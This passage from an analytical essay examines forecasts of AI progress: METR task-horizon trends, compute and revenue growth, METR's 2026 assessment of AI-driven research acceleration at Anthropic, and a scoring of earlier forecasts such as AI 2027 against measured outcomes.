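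The rule also excludes AI-driven research by assumption. In the equations, only compute for experiments limits how fast methods improve, so an AI system that did the work of a thousand researchers would not change the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast fails if AI can keep improving its own software on a fixed amount of hardware. When they add human researchers to the equations, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That check uses OpenAI's past hiring, though, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden supply of AI labor.

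### Money, chips and power

The inputs to AI development have grown at very different rates. The first three rows of the table come from figures that Tadepalli collected, and the revenue figures come from Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models (2024 estimate) | 4.5 times |
| OpenAI's staff since late 2022 | 2.3 times |
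| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.2 times |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, 2024 | 3.2 times |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, 2025 | 4.7 times |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, early 2026, annualized | 8 times |

Chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. To multiply training compute by 4.5 in a year, a developer therefore has to spend about 3.5 times as much. Revenue grew faster than that in 2025 and early 2026, so companies could in principle have used sales to pay for the growth in compute.

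That may not last. Todd's figures combine OpenAI's revenue, which is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, with Anthropic's, which is growing 10-fold, and leave out Google's Gemini. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose. If Anthropic's growth slows to OpenAI's rate, combined revenue will grow only about as fast as the spending it has to cover.

The absolute sums are also becoming hard to raise. By a rough 2025 estimate, a five-gigawatt data center campus would cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing equipment. Another fivefold expansion at the same prices would cost $1 trillion. *METR Time Horizons* likewise projects that further scaling after 2030 will cost trillions of dollars. Larger sites also take longer to plan and build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, argue that these lead times will slow the growth of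 compute.

### Is the fast pace a one-time gain?

Reinforcement learning could have made task horizons grow faster after 2024 even if total training compute kept growing at the same rate. It began as a tiny part of training, so developers could expand it quickly. If total training compute quadruples each year while the share for reinforcement learning rises from 3% to 50% over two years, reinforcement learning compute grows about 16-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth soon falls back to about fourfold a year, the same rate as total compute.

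*METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the fast pace would end. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend predicted, putting them two years ahead of it. Growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The essay also considered two alternatives. AI could max out the benchmarks without matching people's general abilities, or the pace could continue and AI would match those abilities in the late 2020s.

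The slowdown has not appeared in the 50% horizons so far. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than twice as long as a year of growth at the old pace would have produced, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon.

The 80% horizons fit the argument better. A reader of the essay pointed out that their growth seemed to return to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3. They doubled about every six months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, but these estimates depend heavily on the steepness of the fitted curve, which is uncertain.

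Companies do not publish the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which would be the best test. dprkay thinks, without citing data, that the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If that is right, something else must have kept 50% horizons growing quickly in 2026, possibly the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The fast pace may therefore come from several one-time gains in a row, and whether it continues would depend on developers finding another.

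### Why growth might be exponential at all

In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, task horizons grow exponentially because compute does. Another possible explanation is that developers fix the most common failures first.

Suppose agents can fail in many ways and, ranked from most to least common, each kind of failure is 10% rarer than the one before it. If developers remove the seven most common kinds with every new model, the total failure rate falls each time to 0.9⁷, or 48%, of its previous value. If the horizon is inversely proportional to that rate, as in Ord's half-life model, it roughly doubles with each model. Developers have little reason to work on failures that typically appear only after hours of work until they have fixed the more common ones.

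In this account, growth could speed up if each repair removed more kinds of failure, or if developers made repairs faster. Reinforcement learning might make repairs faster, because it can work on any failure that a program can detect.

The explanation depends on how quickly the failures get rarer. If the tenth most common kind of failure were a hundredth as frequent as the first, and the hundredth a ten-thousandth, the total failure rate would fall only in inverse proportion to the number of kinds fixed. The horizon would grow by about the same number of minutes with every model, which METR's data clearly contradict. Nobody has measured these frequencies, so the explanation shows only that steady exponential growth doesn't require a special cause.

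Neither explanation accounts for a possible change in how agents work. People can work on one project for years because they keep learning from it. If developers found a way for models to keep learning as they work, task horizons could rise abruptly, by an amount that would be hard to predict from past growth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

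The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their earlier growth.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, range across other ways of analyzing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
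| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's figure more reliable. The first explanation is plausible because OpenAI's scores on the public index had already started rising faster in 2024, and some of Anthropic's acceleration could be the same change happening later.

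The estimated acceleration depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model gave an acceleration of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 with newer internal models. dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller change in slope also fits, and suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

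Anthropic took a similar but more cautious position in August, telling the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

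The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

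Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said this information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily have settled the matter.

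Bot Mutiny also reports two problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors contributed to the first gains in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment pointed to hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

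Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as productive for that alone to double the pace of AI progress.

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If they normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.
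2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain keeps rising. After several months of fast progress, Cotra puts it at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff gave estimates of up to 12 times in informal polls, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought about their answers for long. Kwa (2026) instead uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree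 with this analysis.

How much of the acceleration AI can explain depends on how much more productive it makes researchers. If AI made them only 2.5 times as productive, then by Cotra's first two steps, methods would improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast. That is the bottom of METR's range. The rest of the acceleration would need another cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes one. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

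software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labor alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Labor alone would then account for 46% of the gain, which matches Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below 50%.

This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. It does depend on how one assigns credit, since AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Progress would slow if compute for experiments ran short, however productive the agents became, and this matters more for forecasting than how credit is assigned.

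Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so the acceleration so far comes from researchers working with AI.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and greater organizational investment.

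A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company may need increasing help from AI to keep its index rising at the same rate. Or Kavukcuoglu may have meant models that Google had finished since the October report. But neither statement estimates how fast Google would have progressed without AI, so neither can be used to check METR's figure for Anthropic.

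OpenAI has reported mostly on what its agents do and how much its researchers use them. It believes agents are speeding up its research, though by less than these measures of activity might suggest.

Spending on agents could become a limit. dprkay reads from OpenAI's charts that users at the 90th percentile doubled their spending between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day at list prices. If the true cost is a tenth of that, they spend $750 a day. Three more doublings would bring this to $6,000 a day, or $1.5 million per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI could avoid some of this increase by using tokens more efficiently, but spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

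The three accounts measure different things, so they do not show that Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research. METR's assessment is the only one that both estimates a change in the speed of overall progress and comes from outside the company, but it relies mainly on benchmark scores and on evidence the public cannot see.

### Cheaper work on old tasks and ability at new ones

In an October paper, Tadepalli examines whether AI could keep speeding up AI research with no growth in compute or human staff, a scenario often called a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. In simpler models of research, researchers are interchangeable, so enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher.

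Efficiency without capability leaves people as the bottleneck. Research needs many kinds of work that cannot fully replace each other, so the tasks only people can do limit the total. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even unlimited AI labor cannot raise research output above

human-only output ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how well one kind of task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The ceiling is then about 6 times human-only output when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

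Even a very capable AI system can supply only limited labor if it takes a lot of compute to run. For example, if the available compute supplies AI labor equal to twice the human staff, total output can be at most three times what people would produce alone, even if AI can do 90% of the tasks. Running more copies of the system requires either more compute or a system that does the same work with less.

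An explosion requires each doubling of research effort to at least double both efficiency and the ceiling. Tadepalli estimates the number of doublings as follows:

efficiency: 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability: (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

In both lines, 0.86 is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of research staff, and 0.92 is the same measure for efficiency, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the second line, 1.93 is the growth of METR's horizon since 2023, 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software, and 0.39 is 1 − σ. The 1.31 describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and it implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the remaining human work.

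Capability easily meets the threshold, but the 60% figure is based on only 15 METR tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to 30%.

Efficiency barely passes, at 1.07, and modest changes in the data would reverse the result. Half of its weight comes from the falling price of running the best-value open models. Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower decline when they included all open models, and using that rate would cut the result to about 0.5. Leaving out Tadepalli's slowest estimate, which counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, would instead raise it to about 1.3.

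When Tadepalli varied all inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, so how fast AI becomes cheaper to run could matter more than how fast horizons grow.

### How much of horizon growth comes from software?

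The 46% share for software comes from the estimates by Whitfill and colleagues, with a range of 31% to 71%. It compares the yearly growth of efficiency, 1.27 in natural logarithms, with the growth of training compute, 1.50:

1.27 ÷ (1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46

But that estimate reflects the period when horizons doubled about every 6.5 months, while Tadepalli applies it to the faster growth since 2023. If training compute grew at the same rate throughout, its contribution to horizon growth stayed at about 0.45 × 1.50, or 0.68 a year. That is about half of the older growth rate, 1.29, but only 35% of the newer one, 1.93. Software would then account for about 65% of recent growth. "Software" here covers reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer, and everything else except larger training runs.

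If software accounts for 65% of the growth in task horizons, horizons would still double about every 6.6 months if training compute stopped growing, as long as software kept improving at its recent rate. With Tadepalli's figure of 46%, they would double every 9.4 months.

The two models disagree about whether software could keep improving. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better methods come only from experiments, which need compute, so growth would gradually die out if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so AI labor can keep software improving as long as it is efficient and capable enough.

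Existing data do not show which model is closer to the truth. Tadepalli cites a study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how easily AI companies can replace compute with research labor. They found that labor was a good substitute when they counted all research compute, but could not replace compute at all when they counted only experiments as large as frontier training runs. AI could therefore greatly speed up research that relies on small experiments, while a shortage of compute would still hold back research that has to be tested at full scale.

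## How have earlier extrapolations turned out?

Since March 2025, most forecasts of time horizons have been too low. Those that extended METR's long-run trend missed by the most, while those that assumed the faster post-2024 pace would continue came close. A few forecasters expected even faster growth and overshot.

### What a fair test requires

A curve that fits past data well can still predict badly. On 7 April 2026, before METR published a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted it from the model's benchmark scores. Six kinds of curve, each fitted to the same 19 earlier models, gave predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The curve with the closest fit (R² = 0.978, where 1 is perfect) gave the lowest prediction. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than twice that prediction.

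A fair test of an extrapolation needs a dated forecast, a stated range and an outcome measured the same way. The date rules out hindsight, and the range shows how surprising a miss is. A range from a forecaster's 20th to 80th percentile should contain the outcome about 60% of the time, so it takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster. Keeping the measure the same is the hardest condition to meet here, because METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and again in November.

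### The long-run line

METR's March 2025 paper estimated that task horizons were doubling about every seven months. Extrapolating at that pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon gives 3.1 hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model's horizon at 12 hours, which the extrapolation would not have reached until March 2027. An error in the starting point does not explain the gap, because even starting from 1.8 hours, the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence interval, gives only 5.5 hours for February 2026.

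Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted a trend line only to frontier models from 2023 and 2024, then tested it on later models withheld from the fit, as Epoch AI did with its curves. A rough refit to seven models from GPT-4 to o1 gives a doubling time of about six and a half months. All eight later models had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. The gap grew from 1.9-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.6-fold for Opus 4.6, so the line also underestimated the growth rate.

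The eight misses are not independent, because every model ran on the same tasks. The researchers also chose the cutoff afterwards, to match the arrival of coding agents in February 2025.

Their own projection, from October 2026, was made before the outcome was known. The trend since 2023, with horizons doubling every 129 days, reaches a 40-hour working week around December 2026, and the trend since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. On 20 November, METR reported a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra.

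### The ever-faster curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The accompanying task-horizon curve was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

A made-up example shows how such a curve behaves. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

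4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 40 months, however large n is. Compared with a steady four-month doubling, the horizon is only 1.3 times as long after one year, 6.5 times as long after two, and more than 7,000 times as long after three. A good match in the first year is therefore weak evidence that growth is faster than exponential.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, looked like evidence against the curve until METR changed its tasks. On the original tasks, the 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 25 minutes for GPT-5, a doubling time of 7.3 months, which suggested a return to the old pace. Donahue's list of METR's later figures gives 12 and 38 minutes for the same models, a doubling time of 3.2 months, which continues the fast pace.

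Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded it the following February. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. METR's 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario team's April 2025 model. However, the graph the team originally shared contained an error and rose faster than intended. Against that graph, the pace was 0.66. A strict scorer should use the graph that readers saw, and by that measure the forecast was too fast.

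Across all their numerical predictions, the forecasters estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to 75%. The scenario was never their median forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later.

### Forecasts between the old pace and the new

ryan_greenblatt had thought early in 2025 that a horizon of eight hours might be possible by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used. Greenblatt's August review suggested that OpenAI's o3 might have been a one-time bump, and forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. That was slower than Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 but faster than the long-run pace. A reader of the review instead expected the recent four-month pace to continue without speeding up further.

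In the same review, Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. By spring 2026, the estimate had risen to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt explains that several models in a row had exceeded expectations. Greenblatt also now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, after earlier expecting it to be slower.

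In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate a little in case the faster recent pace was real.

Cotra withdrew the forecast in March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours.

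Cotra was also impressed that agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. But success on such projects is a poor guide to performance on METR's suite, because agents can easily test their work and keep fixing it. Greenblatt had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, and now estimates that they are about 20 times as long.

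### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its dates both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 it published a new forecasting model with later dates. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The group forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029, and Lifland's early 2032.

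In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these medians forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because the forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). If the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025, doubling every 5.5 months gives 22 hours a year later, while doubling every 4 months gives 38 hours, close to GPT-6 Astra's result. If it starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours instead, doubling every 4 months gives 62 hours. Scoring a doubling time therefore requires a starting point, and a single unusually good model can distort the result.

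In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues again moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Because the speedup is an estimate, it is weaker evidence that the forecast was wrong than a measured task horizon would be.

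### Which way the errors ran

The table compares the forecasts with what METR later measured. Figures are 50% horizons unless otherwise noted, and an asterisk marks GPT-6 Astra's result on METR's new suite. The August 2025 forecasts have two values because METR's revision changed GPT-5's starting horizon.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
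| Seven-month line, for GPT-5 | March 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.0 |
| Seven-month line, for Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2025 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 |
| Seven-month line, for November 2026 | March 2025 | 8 hours | about 40 hours* | 5 |
| *AI 2027*, shared graph (80% horizon) | April 2025 | faster than exponential | slower than the graph | 0.66 (pace) |
| *AI 2027*, intended curve (80% horizon) | April 2025 | faster than exponential | about as predicted | 1.04 (pace) |
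| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling, for November 2026 | August 2025 | 15.5 or 23 hours | about 40 hours* | 2.6 or 1.7 |
| The reader's four-month doubling, for November 2026 | after August 2025 review | 31 or 46 hours | about 40 hours* | 1.3 or 0.9 |
| Cotra's first forecast, for the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | about 40 hours* so far | 1.7 |
| Cotra's revised guess, for the end of 2026 | March 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours* so far | under 0.4 |
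| Donahue's main forecast, for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 1 |

Cotra's January forecast has held up better than the March guess that replaced it. The outcome so far is at the upper edge of the January range. Getting from 40 hours to 100 would take 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's latest pace. The March guess will therefore probably be too high, unless METR measures a model far above the trend before the end of the year.

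The accuracy of earlier extrapolations depended on which trend they followed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between that pace and the earlier, slower trend, which seemed cautious but proved too slow. Most members of a panel that included experts and professional-level forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached it in April.

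Doubting extrapolation altogether did no better. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts based on straight lines, but its author added a note in 2026 admitting to being wrong.

Forecasters often underestimated progress on time horizons and mathematics, but not on every measure, so these misses don't justify always forecasting above the trend. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of that year, and the actual score was 81%.

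### Prices and training efficiency

No one appears to have published a dated forecast, with a range, for prices or training efficiency that can now be checked against what happened. Researchers have mostly estimated how fast prices fell and training efficiency improved in the past.

Another benchmark, Aider, provides a weaker test of those past rates. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of its coding tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. The table applies three yearly rates from earlier studies to the starting price.

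| Assumed yearly fall | Price after eight months |
|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (SWE-bench Verified, best-value models) | $66 |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's median, all data) | $14 |
| 200-fold (Epoch AI's median, data since January 2024) | $5.50 |
| Actual | $4.80 |

The steepest rate comes closest, but the test is biased toward steep rates. The Aider series starts when a model first reached the score, which is often when prices fall fastest.

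Predictions about training efficiency are even harder to score because developers rarely disclose their training compute. For *AI 2027*'s prediction about the largest training run, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that nobody had used substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 did, but they could not be sure.

### How the ceiling hides errors

The suite METR used until November could not measure the models needed to test many of the 2026 forecasts. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A result of "at least 16" hours for Mythos Preview would fit a forecast of either 20 hours or 60. The 80% horizon is a better check on Donahue's forecast because it is well within the suite's range. Donahue's main curve predicted 2.7 hours, and METR estimated 3.1.

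Even a result below the ceiling can be too imprecise to test a forecast well. Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains the whole of Cotra's January range, so when Cotra withdrew the forecast, the model's true horizon could have been far below 15 hours or already above 40.

The ceiling also affects new trend lines. Malo and colleagues follow METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. The rule removes only high results, so it tends to make the fitted line too shallow.

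Adding longer tasks to a test suite lets it measure longer horizons but makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. With a later correction included, METR's January 2026 revision made GPT-5's measured horizon about 1.5 times as long. If the November suite had the same effect on GPT-6 Astra, the model's 40-hour horizon would be about 27 hours on the older tasks, close to Cotra's original median forecast of 24. The seven-month doubling trend would still have predicted less than a third of those 27 hours.

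Even with enough long tasks to test on, very long horizons may be hard to interpret. Cotra points out that teams can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces. An agent that reliably handles two-week tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by coordinating with other agents, and its horizon would jump without much gain in skill.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In a simple version of their model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated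 coder in May 2028. But scoring this forecast will require agreement on how large the uplift is. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, twice Kokotajlo's estimate for August.
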